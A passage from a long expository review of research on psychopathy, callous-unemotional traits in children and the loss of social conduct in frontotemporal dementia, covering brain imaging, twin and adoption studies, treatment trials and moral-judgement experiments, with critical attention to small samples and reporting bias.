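Much of the early evidence came from very small groups. One influential experiment on fearful faces had six psychopathic participants and nine others, according to NEJM Clinician. Many studies also examined only the brain regions where researchers expected a difference. Deming and Koenigs found 68 such studies, which mostly examined regions such as the amygdala. A study that examines only the amygdala cannot detect a difference elsewhere in the brain.

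Deming and Koenigs therefore pooled only studies that had searched the whole brain. The 25 studies they included reported 460 locations where activity rose or fell with psychopathy. The right amygdala was more active in people with psychopathy, although the researchers had expected it to be less active. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain, was less active. This area helps to process pain and control attention, so its reduced activity would fit either Blair's theory or Newman's. Many of the overactive regions belong to a network that is normally less active when people concentrate on the outside world, and the researchers suggested that it may compete for attention in psychopathy.

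An earlier meta-analysis had found nearly the opposite, with weaker activity in the right amygdala, but none of its findings reappeared in Deming and Koenigs's analysis. Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021) then reported in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* that they had confirmed the earlier findings, including the one in the amygdala. One of them had led the earlier analysis, and they described their own as exploratory. One important difference in method is that the earlier analysis counted every reported location, which gives most weight to studies that list many of them. Deming and Koenigs instead counted each study's results as a unit, because Meffert's study alone supplied 109 of the 460 locations in their data.

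Deming and Koenigs averaged 25 studies that asked people to do such different things as lying, looking at drugs, judging moral dilemmas and watching hands. If psychopathy reduces the amygdala's response to frightened faces but increases it during some other task, the average would hide this. A preliminary analysis of the studies on social emotions also found no reduction, but there were too few for it to be reliable. The amygdala also has several parts that may behave differently, as the South African patients with basolateral damage showed. The results look more consistent in youths. In 2008, Marsh and colleagues found that the amygdala responded less to fearful faces, though not to angry ones, in children and teenagers with callous-unemotional traits than in others. In 2013, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues reported that, among boys with conduct problems, two brain regions involved in feeling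 pain responded less to pictures of other people's pain in those with more callous traits. But these groups were small too, and most of these studies examined chosen regions rather than the whole brain.

Researchers have also measured the size of different parts of the brain, but part of the problem is how review articles describe the results. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared 38 original studies with 45 reviews of them. The original studies found no significant difference in 64 per cent of their 791 comparisons, but only 9 per cent of the 1,001 results reported in the reviews were findings of no significant difference.

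The amygdala findings show how large the distortion is. Of 13 original results, six showed no difference in psychopathy, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two showed more complicated differences. The reviews mentioned amygdala findings 116 times. If they had reflected the original results fairly, about 54 of those mentions would have been of studies that found no difference, but only three were. All 15 reviews that recommended using the findings in criminal justice concluded that psychopathy has a biological basis in the brain.

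Jalava's team called this coding bias, meaning that reviewers pick out positive results from studies that also contain negative ones. The team didn't show that anyone did so deliberately, but their figures show that the reviews made the evidence look much more consistent than it was. The figures don't prove that the brains are normal, because small studies can miss real differences. Some of the same researchers later joined Deming and Koenigs to review studies of the medial frontal cortex, another region often linked to psychopathy, and reported in 2024 that most of the results were null.

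The 2025 study by Pieperhoff's team used better methods, and its results don't fit the theories neatly. The team compared 39 men who scored 20 or more on the checklist with 39 men from the general public. The psychopathic men's brains were 1.45 per cent smaller overall, but the groups may have differed in intelligence and drug use, and either could explain such a small gap. Within the psychopathic group, men with higher scores on Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial traits, had smaller volumes in several deep regions that help to control behaviour. Scores on Factor 1, which covers callous and manipulative traits, were not reliably linked to the volume of any region.

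Factor 1 is the part of psychopathy that bears on social instincts, so this result is disappointing for anyone hoping to see what is missing on a brain scan. Perhaps 39 men were too few, or callousness has different causes in different men. Even the finding on Factor 2 may not hold up. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* collected 22 locations in the frontal cortex where earlier studies had linked Factor 2 to the amount of grey matter. In all 22, higher scores went with more grey matter, whereas Pieperhoff's team found weak signs of the opposite in some frontal areas.

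### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If psychopathy is a weak response to others' distress, some people should have an unusually strong one. Each year a few hundred people in the United States donate a kidney to a stranger. The operation is painful and carries a small risk of death, and donors get nothing material in return.

In 2014, Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 of these donors and 20 similar people who had not donated while they looked at faces. The donors' right amygdala was larger than the non-donors' and responded more strongly to frightened expressions. Those whose amygdala responded more were also better at recognising fear in faces. The researchers described this as the reverse of the pattern in psychopathy.

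Marsh's group later found that the donors' brains responded more similarly to their own pain and a stranger's than other people's brains did. In another experiment, participants chose how much money to share with people at different social distances. The donors' generosity fell much less steeply than other people's as the recipient became more distant. In South African patients with damage to part of the amygdala, generosity fell more steeply than usual. The donors and the patients therefore provide two separate kinds of evidence connecting the amygdala to generosity towards strangers.

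Sonne and Gash place psychopathic people and these donors at opposite ends of a spectrum from selfish to selfless, with most people in the middle. Their curve illustrates a proposal and does not plot measured data. The extremes of a scale can also have different causes. For example, very short people may have a rare genetic condition, while very tall people have ordinary genes for height. Donors may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to distress, such as how they judge the risk of surgery.

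The comparison is also weak because Marsh's team did not scan any psychopathic people in the donor study. The claim that the two groups are opposites therefore depends on earlier evidence that psychopathy weakens the amygdala's response to fear, a finding that Deming and Koenigs failed to reproduce. The donors' strong response may well be real, and it makes sense that people who react more to fear in others would help them more. To show that psychopathic people are the opposite, researchers would need to give both groups the same tests, with enough people in each, and publish the results even if they found no difference.

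## Why do some children develop callous-unemotional traits?

Decades of crime, drug use and confinement may have changed a psychopathic prisoner's brain and habits before researchers study him. Researchers can study children who show little guilt or concern for others much earlier in life. They can compare these children with their twins, observe their parents and occasionally follow them from birth. Genes and upbringing both seem to contribute to the traits, but it is less clear which reaction is weak in these children to begin with.

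### Measuring the traits

Parents, teachers or the children themselves usually fill in the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, a 24-statement questionnaire. Some statements are about callousness, such as not caring who gets hurt, and others are about not trying at school or hiding one's feelings. Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, analysed parents' answers about 5,092 pairs of 16-year-old twins and found that the statements about hiding feelings partly measure something separate from the rest.

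Many of the largest studies measure these traits with only seven statements, including whether the child is considerate, feels guilty after doing wrong, shows emotions and has at least one good friend. An autistic child who cares about other people could score badly on the last two. Parents also answer the statements inconsistently. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) reports how well answers to the different statements agreed when the children were seven. This internal consistency was 0.74 for teachers but only 0.45 for parents, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

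The American psychiatric manual lets clinicians record callous-unemotional traits in a child with conduct disorder who has shown at least two of four signs for a year or more: lack of remorse, lack of empathy, indifference to their own performance and shallow emotion. The World Health Organization's equivalent also lets clinicians record the traits in children with oppositional defiant disorder, a milder pattern of defiance and anger.

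Not all callous children behave badly. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding's group studied 3,687 pairs of twins from England and Wales. Teachers rated 612 of the children at least 1.3 standard deviations above average for callous-unemotional traits, which is roughly the top tenth. Among them, 234 (38 per cent) were also at least that far above average for antisocial behaviour. Of the 444 highly antisocial children, 53 per cent also had high callous-unemotional scores. Viding and colleagues noted in 2013 that callous children without serious conduct problems often have milder ones, as well as poor relationships with other children.

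### What twins show

The 2005 study examined why some children have extreme scores, which may have different causes from ordinary variation. The researchers selected the high-scoring children and measured how much closer their twins were to the average. Suppose the selected children average 2 standard deviations above the mean, their identical twins 1.4 and their fraternal twins 0.8. The identical twins are then 70 per cent as far above the mean as the selected children, and the fraternal twins 40 per cent. Doubling the 30-point gap between these percentages gives a heritability of 0.6 for extreme scores.

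The actual estimates, which *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists with their ranges of uncertainty, were:

| What was extreme | Heritability | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Callous-unemotional traits | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Antisocial behaviour with the traits | 0.81 | 0.50 to 1.12 |
| Antisocial behaviour without the traits | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |

The bottom two rows became influential because they suggest that children misbehave for different reasons, with genes the main influence on callous children, and family and neighbourhood mattering more for the others. But the ranges overlap a lot, and both include impossible values. The heritability estimate for the traits themselves is more reliable. Blair, Roberson-Nay and colleagues (2018), in *The genetic underpinnings of callous-unemotional traits*, reviewed 24 studies with usable figures and put it between 36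 and 67 per cent.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of how the traits change. It used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16 to estimate each child's general level of the traits and how fast the child's score rose or fell. Genes accounted for 76.5 per cent of the differences in level, but only 43.6 per cent of the differences in the rate of change. The figure for level is higher than in most studies partly because combining four ratings removes some of the error in each. Almost all of the genetic influence on change came from genes that did not influence the level. Some genes may therefore affect a young child's reactions to people, while others matter only later, perhaps by affecting how well a teenager plans or hides their feelings.

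### What high heritability leaves open

If a cold, unresponsive baby gets less affection from its parents, and this makes it colder still, the whole process will show up as genetic in a twin study. Identical twins would both be unresponsive and both get less affection, while fraternal twins would differ more in both respects. So genes may work partly through how parents behave.

Upbringing can also change the average even when heritability is high. If every parent in a country became warmer and every child's score fell by two points, the differences between children would stay the same, and so would the heritability. According to *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*, a 2026 study, some people took the early twin results to mean that treatments aimed at parents would work less well for callous children.

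Heritability can also differ between groups of children. Clinicians call callous children "primary" if they are not anxious and "secondary" if they are. One theory is that secondary children start with normal reactions and shut them down because of abuse or other adversity. If so, their environment should matter more. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in 1,196 American twins and 13,486 British ones in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*. In both samples, the influence of experiences that twins do not share grew as anxiety increased. Genetic influence fell with anxiety only in the larger sample.

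This fits the theory, but the researchers did not measure whether adversity caused the traits. The result also depended on parents' ratings of both anxiety and callousness, and these calculations count measurement error as unshared experience. If the theory is right, some callous children never had a strong reaction to distress, while others had one and lost it. Only the first group would provide much evidence about what is innate.

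### The missing genes

Researchers have not found any gene that reliably makes children callous. Early studies tested a few likely genes in fewer than 200 children each, and their results conflicted. In 2013, Viding and colleagues searched the whole genome, testing about 1.7 million common variants in 2,930 children. No variant passed the strict threshold needed to rule out chance across so many tests. The sample was large enough to suggest that no single common variant explains more than about 1 per cent of the differences in callous-unemotional traits between children.

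They also estimated how much of the variation all the common variants explain together. The method compares thousands of unrelated people and checks whether those who share slightly more DNA are also more alike. It gave a heritability of 7 per cent, with a margin of error that included zero, whereas comparing twins in the same study gave 64 per cent. For height, the DNA method gave 42 per cent and the twin method 80 per cent, so the DNA method was working.

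This gap is hard to explain. The DNA method misses rare variants and genes that act only in combination. Combinations seem unlikely to be the main reason, because they would make fraternal twins much less than half as alike as identical twins. The correlations were 0.31 for fraternal twins and 0.63 for identical twins, or about half. Viding and colleagues saw no particular reason why rare variants should matter more for callousness than for other traits. They also thought it unlikely that twin studies overestimate the heritability.

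A much larger study, of about a million people, has not helped much so far. Geneticists used it to build a score that predicts "externalising" behaviour, such as rule-breaking and impulsiveness. Bright, Rayner and colleagues (2025), in *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours*, calculated this score for thousands of fraternal twins. On average, it explained 1.4 per cent of the variation in conduct problems but only 0.4 per cent in callous-unemotional traits. Within pairs, who share their parents and home but not all their genes, the twin with the higher score was not reliably more callous. The genes linked to impulsiveness therefore seem to be a poor guide to who lacks concern for others, and nobody has yet done a genetic search of similar size for callousness itself.

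### Separating genes from parenting

Children usually get their genes and their upbringing from the same people. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) found that parents with more psychopathic traits were harsher and less warm, and that their teenagers were more callous. The harsh parenting may have made the teenagers callous, or the parents may have passed on genes that made both generations cold. The teenagers' coldness may also have made their parents harsher.

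Comparing identical twins helps because differences between them cannot come from their inherited genes. *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression* (Waller, Hyde and colleagues, 2018) found that the twin who received harsher parenting tended to be more callous, and the twin who received more warmth tended to be less so. But the researchers measured parenting and callousness at the same time, so the parents may have been reacting to an existing difference. An earlier study by Viding's group controlled for how callous the twins were at the start and found no later effect of harsh parenting.

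Adoption studies separate the two influences more cleanly. In the United States, the Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 children whose birth mothers gave them up for adoption, typically two days after birth. The birth mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour, and the researchers used the ten most serious items. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying task and counted how often they said things like "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated their children's behaviour.

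Adopted children were more callous if their birth mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour, even though those mothers had not raised them. A difference of one standard deviation in the birth mother's behaviour went with a difference of 0.16 of a standard deviation in the child's callousness. The birth mother's behaviour was not linked to defiance or poor attention in the child. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous, by a similar amount, even after the researchers allowed for how callous the children already were at 18 months. Shared genes can't explain this link, because the adoptive mothers were not related to the children.

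The researchers then checked whether praise changed the inherited risk. The link between birth mothers' antisocial behaviour and children's callous-unemotional traits was 0.24 among children whose adoptive mothers gave little praise, and 0.01, effectively zero, among those whose adoptive mothers gave a lot. Two toddlers with equally antisocial birth mothers might therefore turn out quite differently if only one had an adoptive mother who noticed and encouraged good behaviour.

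These effects are small, since a link of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between children. The adoptive mothers who gave the praise also rated the children, and a warm mother may judge her child more kindly. Some of the risk passed on by the birth mothers may have come from pregnancy rather than genes, although the researchers adjusted for complications. The adoptive families were wealthy, with typical incomes above $100,000, and few of the toddlers had serious behaviour problems. The study provides good evidence that inherited risk does not fix how a child turns out, but not that praise alone would prevent severe callousness.

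### Too little fear, or too little affection?

In the Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner propose that two inherited tendencies lead to callousness, low fear and low enjoyment of closeness with other people. According to *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning*, low fear makes it harder for a child to learn from punishment and from other people's distress that something they did was harmful.

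Suppose a toddler bites his sister, she screams and their father tells him off. The scream and the telling-off alarm most toddlers, who also dislike having upset people they want to be close to. Either feeling can discourage biting, so a fearless child who loves company still has a reason to stop, as does a timid child who cares little for company. A fearless child who cares little for company has little reason to stop, except to avoid any inconvenient consequences.

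This would help explain why S.M. isn't callous, since she has almost no fear but enjoys being with people. The model also overlaps with Blair's account of psychopathy, but Blair's mechanism responds only to distress, not to threats in general.

*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016) tested fearlessness and lack of affection in the same adopted children. Fearless birth mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months. Positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened this link. Less affectionate birth mothers also tended to have callous children, but the study could not show that the children became callous because they had inherited a lack of affection. The evidence is therefore stronger for inherited fearlessness than for inherited coldness. However, a toddler's affection is hard to measure, so the study may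 have missed a real link.

### Looking at the eyes

In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues tested whether boys with callous traits are bad at recognising fear because they do not look at people's eyes, as Adolphs's team had shown for S.M. a year earlier. The boys did poorly when they could look wherever they liked, but as well as other boys when told to look at the eyes. According to *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?*, the problem returned when they had to look at the mouth.

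Dadds later watched boys aged 5 to 16 with their parents. Those with high callous traits made less eye contact with both their mother and their father, although their mothers looked at them no less than other mothers looked at their sons. He thought the reduced eye contact could start in infancy. A baby who rarely looks at eyes would then see fewer signs of distress, and would benefit less from a loving parent because much of a parent's affection shows in the face.

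Some later studies found that callous children look at eyes less often and for less time, but others found no difference. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, a 2024 review, describes a clinical sample of 73 young people aged 11 to 16. Those with more callous traits glanced towards frightened eyes about as readily as the others did. Among those with impulsive conduct problems, however, the more callous ones were less likely to move their gaze from the mouth to the eyes.

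The 2006 result shows only that the boys could name fear once they looked at the eyes. Adults with psychopathy can often name an emotion without being moved by it, so looking at the eyes may help a child recognize fear without making the child care. To show that it also makes children care, researchers would have to train young children to look at eyes and find that their concern for others increased.

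### A face and a red ball

If the problem begins with how children look at people, it might be visible before they have learned much about them. *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy* (Bedford, Pickles and colleagues, 2015) tested this in 213 British infants. When the babies were about five weeks old, an examiner held each one lying back on her lap and moved her face slowly from side to side, then did the same with a red ball. The researchers scored how far the baby's eyes and head followed each. They used the difference between the scores to measure interest in faces apart from general alertness, because an alert baby should follow both well. When the children were two and a half, their parents answered questions about callous behaviour.

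Babies who had preferred the face less were more callous two years later, even after the researchers controlled for poverty and the mother's antisocial traits and smoking during pregnancy. Each standard deviation decrease in face preference was associated with an increase in callousness of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but notable for a test that takes a few minutes.

When the researchers looked at girls and boys separately, the link was clear only among girls. The difference between the sexes could easily have arisen by chance, so this doesn't show that the link exists only in girls. A mother's sensitivity to her baby at seven months also predicted lower callousness in girls, but in the whole group this effect faded once the researchers allowed for other factors. Dadds's theory predicts that sensitive mothering helps less when a baby pays little attention to faces,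 but the researchers found no sign of this.

A difference at five weeks suggests that experience is not the only cause. It fits a weaker newborn tendency to turn towards faces, or less reward from looking at them. But callousness at two and a half is an uncertain sign of callousness later, and a toddler who seems not to care may be autistic, slow to talk or behaving normally for that age. The infants who later showed callousness seem to have differed from the start, whereas the infants in Jones and Klin's study who were later diagnosed with autism looked at eyes normally at two months. The two studies used very different tests, though, so this contrast is tentative.

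*Callous–Unemotional Traits and Their Association with Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2026 review, describes supporting evidence from an experiment with slightly older infants, aged 11 to 20 months. Those who paid less attention to faces expressing negative emotions, especially anger, showed less empathy when a carer pretended to hurt her knee and were less likely to help an adult reach for a ball.

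### Do callous children become callous adults?

Most children become slightly less callous between the ages of 7 and 12, and slightly more so by 16. Their ranking among their peers changes much more. In Takahashi and colleagues' study, the correlation between mothers' ratings at 7 and at 16 was 0.31. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this correlation would mean that only about 22 per cent of the children in the top tenth at 7 were still there at 16, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

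This calculation exaggerates how many children really change, because a seven-statement questionnaire is imprecise and a child near the cutoff can cross it by chance. Longer questionnaires and shorter gaps between assessments give higher correlations. But the calculation still shows why a single high score at age seven is a poor reason to expect a callous teenager. Viding's group has identified groups of children whose scores stay high, stay low, rise or fall, though the size of each group depends on where researchers set the boundaries.

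According to the 2026 study of parenting, children with these traits have, as a group, a higher risk of adult psychopathy, violence and antisocial personality disorder than other children with equally severe conduct problems. The link with adult psychopathy is moderate. In 2007, Donald Lynam and colleagues compared mothers' ratings of psychopathic traits in 13-year-old boys with interviewers' ratings of the same people at 24. The correlation was about 0.3, so the early ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the adult ratings. Viding and McCrory (2017) accordingly treat the traits as a marker of risk, not as psychopathy in a child.

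### Can treatment help?

The standard treatment for conduct problems is parent training, which teaches parents to praise good behaviour, give clear instructions and respond consistently to bad behaviour. In some trials, it also appeared to reduce psychopathic traits substantially. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits among Children* describes a trial with 66 families of children aged four to nine, in which home-based training reduced these traits by 0.95 standard deviations. The reduction was still 0.89 after 20 months. Traits fell most where mothers had become less harsh and more consistent. In another trial, with children aged three to five, callous-unemotional traits fell by 0.85 standard deviations and the improvement lasted a year.

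The review gives these figures as changes from before to after treatment, which can make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose treated children improve by 8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 0.8. If untreated children improve by 5 points over the same period, because they are growing up or because their parents sought help at the worst moment, the treatment is responsible for only 3 points, an effect size of 0.3. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits*, a 2024 review, therefore subtracted the change in the comparison group. It also found that studies of adolescents had used six different measures and often reported no effect size.

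Tomlinson and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of the available trials by Perlstein, Fair, Hong and Waller as evidence that children with conduct problems and callous traits benefit from standard treatment, but still behave worse than most children afterwards. This is partly because they start with more severe problems. A child who goes from 30 to 22 on a scale of conduct problems has improved as much as one who goes from 20 to 12, but only the second may now count as typical. Someone who compared only the final scores could wrongly conclude that callous children are untreatable.

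Eva Kimonis and colleagues have adapted parent-child interaction therapy for these children. In this therapy, a therapist watches a parent play with a child and coaches the parent through an earpiece. The adapted version coaches parents to be warmer, relies more on rewards than on punishment, and teaches the child to recognise emotions. The emphasis on rewards follows from research on causes, since a fearless child has less reason to mind being punished. Trials suggest such changes can produce larger gains than standard treatment.

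In one trial of the adapted training, anxious callous children improved faster than the others but lost their gains more quickly afterwards. Perhaps their parents' new warmth helped them at once, but the cause of their anxiety remained after treatment ended. Takahashi and colleagues suggest repeating treatment at different ages, because new genetic and environmental influences on the traits appear as children grow up. Parents may also need help with their own difficulties. *Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits*, published in July 2026, notes that treatments for disruptive behaviour generally work better when they involve carers, but that many focus more on teaching parents to manage behaviour than on the parents' own emotional lives.

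## How does frontotemporal dementia undo social conduct learned over a lifetime?

Unlike callous children, who may never develop much concern for others, people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia lose a concern they have shown for decades. They learned manners, loyalties and moral rules long before the illness, and many can still recite the rules after they stop following them. Their cases help to show which part of good conduct survives as knowledge and which part depends on feelings that must keep working.

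### The disease and its diagnosis

Neurologists diagnose the disease using criteria that an international group published in 2011. The criteria list six features: disinhibition (acting on impulse or ignoring social rules), apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, compulsive or repetitive behaviour, changes in eating, and test results that show planning is more impaired than memory and spatial skills. A person with any three of these has a "possible" diagnosis. A "probable" diagnosis also requires a decline in everyday functioning and typical changes on a brain scan, and a "definite" diagnosis requires examination of brain tissue or a mutation known to cause the disease.

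*Fourteen years later* (Piguet, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) described 110 patients at a Sydney clinic with a probable diagnosis of frontotemporal dementia. Their symptoms began at 58 on average, though one patient was only 32, and they first came to the clinic about four years later. They lived for an average of 10.4 years after the first symptoms. At the first visit, 89 per cent were apathetic, 83 per cent had lost empathy and 81 per cent were disinhibited. Only 15 per cent had the expected pattern of test results, partly because of memory problems, since the criteria require memory to be relatively intact.

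The diagnosis can take up to six years, and about half of patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis, usually depression, according to *Reference‐Group Adjusted Behavioural Dysfunction Questionnaire Score Discriminates Highly Behavioural‐Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*. The diagnosis can also be wrong, as pathologists found when they examined the brains of 27 of the Sydney patients after death and eight had the changes of Alzheimer's disease instead. These eight had behaved much like the others, which suggests that the behaviour depends more on which brain regions are failing than on which disease is destroying them.

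In a large 2025 trial, latozinemab, an antibody for people with one inherited form of frontotemporal dementia, raised the level of the protein they lack but did not slow their decline. In another trial that year, an oxytocin nasal spray slightly reduced apathy.

The damage usually begins in a few connected regions. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, registers the state of the body, including the sensations that accompany emotion. The anterior cingulate cortex helps turn feelings into effort. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracks how good or bad an outcome is likely to be. The front of the temporal lobes stores knowledge about people and the meanings of social words.

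### What patients lose first

Feelings and conduct usually change before memory does, but researchers know little about the exact order in which these changes occur. Most patients reach a clinic years after the first changes, so doctors rely on relatives' memories for the early history. The order also differs between patients, depending partly on whether the frontal or temporal lobes are worse affected.

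In 2006, Katherine Rankin and colleagues tried to measure the loss of warmth that families notice. They asked the relatives of 123 patients with various degenerative brain diseases to rate the patients' concern for others and ability to see things from another person's viewpoint. Patients with lower ratings tended to have lost more tissue in several regions on the right side of the brain, including the front of the temporal lobe.

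Frontotemporal dementia seems to weaken patients' concern for others, not just their ability to follow what is happening. Baez, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia*, showed patients and healthy people scenes in which one person hurt another deliberately or by accident. The patients did worse in several ways. Their problems with planning, recognising emotions or understanding other minds could explain most of these differences, but not their weaker concern for the person who was hurt.

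Embarrassment also weakens. Virginia Sturm and colleagues reported in 2006 that patients jumped at a sudden loud noise much as healthy people did, but showed fewer signs of embarrassment at having jumped. In a later experiment, patients again reacted less than healthy people when they watched recordings of themselves singing. They seem to have lost some of the reaction that comes from imagining how one looks to somebody else, but not all emotion, since they still reacted to the noise.

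Embarrassment depends on noticing that something has gone wrong. Scherling, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2017), in *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?*, recorded the faces and sweating of 17 patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, 20 with Alzheimer's disease and 35 healthy people as they made errors on a quick button-pressing task. The patients with the behavioural variant had impaired emotional responses to their own errors, and the researchers suggested that this is why many of them do not realise they have changed. A person who feels nothing after a mistake has less reason to apologise or to avoid repeating it.

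Disgust is less clearly a social emotion, but it weakens too. In 2012, a group that included Sturm reported that patients reacted less than healthy people to a disgusting film. Many studies have also found that patients are bad at recognising disgust and other negative emotions in faces. However, Kessels, Gerritsen and colleagues (2007), in *Recognition of Facial Expressions of Different Emotional Intensities*, point out that everyone finds negative expressions harder to recognise than happy ones, so a patient who struggled with the whole test would seem to have a special problem with negative expressions.

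Frontotemporal dementia may impair moral emotions most. A Paris team compared moral emotions with emotions that have no moral content. According to Neuroscience News' *Moral emotions, a diagnostic tool for frontotemporal dementia?*, patients with frontotemporal dementia were significantly more impaired on the moral ones, while patients with Alzheimer's disease performed like healthy people on both, so dementia in general does not explain the loss.

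Not everyone with frontotemporal dementia becomes cold or withdrawn. *Acquired Extroversion Associated With Bitemporal Variant of Frontotemporal Dementia* describes three patients who became more outgoing after the disease affected both temporal lobes. The report suggests that damage to both amygdalae might have made them less afraid of people, which would make them resemble S.M. The disease had probably also weakened their social restraint.

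### How often patients break the law

Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a clinic in San Francisco for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They then read the matching notes and counted acts during the illness that broke the law or could have led to legal trouble. The table shows their results beside the average rates from a meta-analysis, *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025). The semantic variant is a related disease that begins in the temporal lobes and makes people gradually lose the meaning of words and objects.

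| Diagnosis | Patients in San Francisco | Criminal behaviour during illness | Criminal behaviour as a first sign | Average rate in the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia | 171 | 37.4% | 14.0% | 52.8% |
| Semantic variant | 89 | 27.0% | 7.8% | 34.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 7.7% | 2.0% | 12.3% |

The offences differed in kind as well as number. An 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease took a pie from a shop that had promised her an exchange, and told the police she had forgotten to pay. A 59-year-old woman with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia visited a stranger's property every day because she enjoyed it, despite being warned that she would be prosecuted. She also liked to empty bags of rubbish from a moving car and watch each piece bounce. The first woman seems to have been confused, but the second understood the warning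 and did not act on it.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the diseases. Disinhibition is a diagnostic feature of the behavioural variant, so a patient who shoplifts is more likely to receive that diagnosis. A doctor who suspects the behavioural variant may also ask more about misconduct and record more of it. "Criminal" is also a broad label here, because it includes public urination and speeding.

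A later Swedish study from Liljegren's group, *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, avoids much of the first problem because pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses from brain tissue. It covered 220 patients and again found more criminal behaviour in frontotemporal dementia. The rates were 42 per cent in frontotemporal dementia and 14.9 per cent in Alzheimer's disease, according to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*. Among patients who had offended, 82 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia did so repeatedly, compared with 53 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. The difference between the diseases therefore seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

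The evidence on violence is less consistent. In San Francisco, 6.4 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant were violent, compared with 2.0 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease, but about half the violence was verbal. In a doctoral thesis that also covers the Swedish patients, Liljegren concluded that physical aggression is more frequent in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. There is good evidence that frontotemporal dementia makes people more likely to steal, trespass and make unwanted sexual advances, but not that it makes them unusually dangerous.

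The meta-analysis's average of 52.8 per cent is also uncertain. Of the 236,360 people it covered, 94 per cent had Alzheimer's disease and only 339 had the behavioural variant. The studies also used different definitions of crime. Schroeter and colleagues found that people with dementia offend more often than the general population early in the illness and less often later, perhaps because advanced dementia leaves them less able to offend.

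### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In 2005, Mendez, Anderson and Shapira published the best-known test of whether patients still know right from wrong, *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*. They gave a questionnaire about moral behaviour and two dilemmas to 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. In the first dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but refuse to push the man, though both actions kill one person to save five.

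All three groups knew the moral rules and gave similar answers about diverting the trolley. But the patients with frontotemporal dementia were more willing to push someone off the footbridge. Mendez and colleagues concluded that the patients had kept their moral knowledge but lost the immediate emotional reaction that stops most people from harming someone with their own hands.

In much of American law, defendants can plead insanity only if they did not understand what they were doing or did not know it was wrong. Liljegren and colleagues note that patients with frontotemporal dementia can often say that an act was wrong, and may do well on ordinary tests of memory and reasoning. A court could therefore hold such a patient fully responsible for behaviour that the disease caused.

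But a questionnaire tests only whether people know a rule, not whether they can use it. Everyone can agree that it is wrong to hurt people. It is harder to judge a woman who tried to poison a friend but failed, or who poisoned one by mistake, because that means weighing her intention against the outcome. In an interview about their research, *Moral Judgment Impairment Can Be Seen With Both Dementia and Stroke*, Agustín Ibáñez and Sandra Baez said that patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia and people who had had a frontal stroke were both bad at combining intention and outcome.

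The disease can also damage different parts of social knowledge separately. Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, distinguished knowing what a kind of behaviour means from knowing what it leads to. For example, someone may be able to explain the word "tactless" but not foresee that a tactless remark will offend a dinner host, and so behave badly partly through ignorance.

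The footbridge answers are also ambiguous, because a person willing to push may care so much about the five that he overcomes his horror, or may feel no horror. Many researchers have called the patients' answers "utilitarian", meaning that they favour whatever saves the most lives. This description has encouraged the idea that antisocial traits lie behind the patients' behaviour. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, a 2023 paper, questions the description and points out that the evidence for it comes from one way of studying moral judgment.

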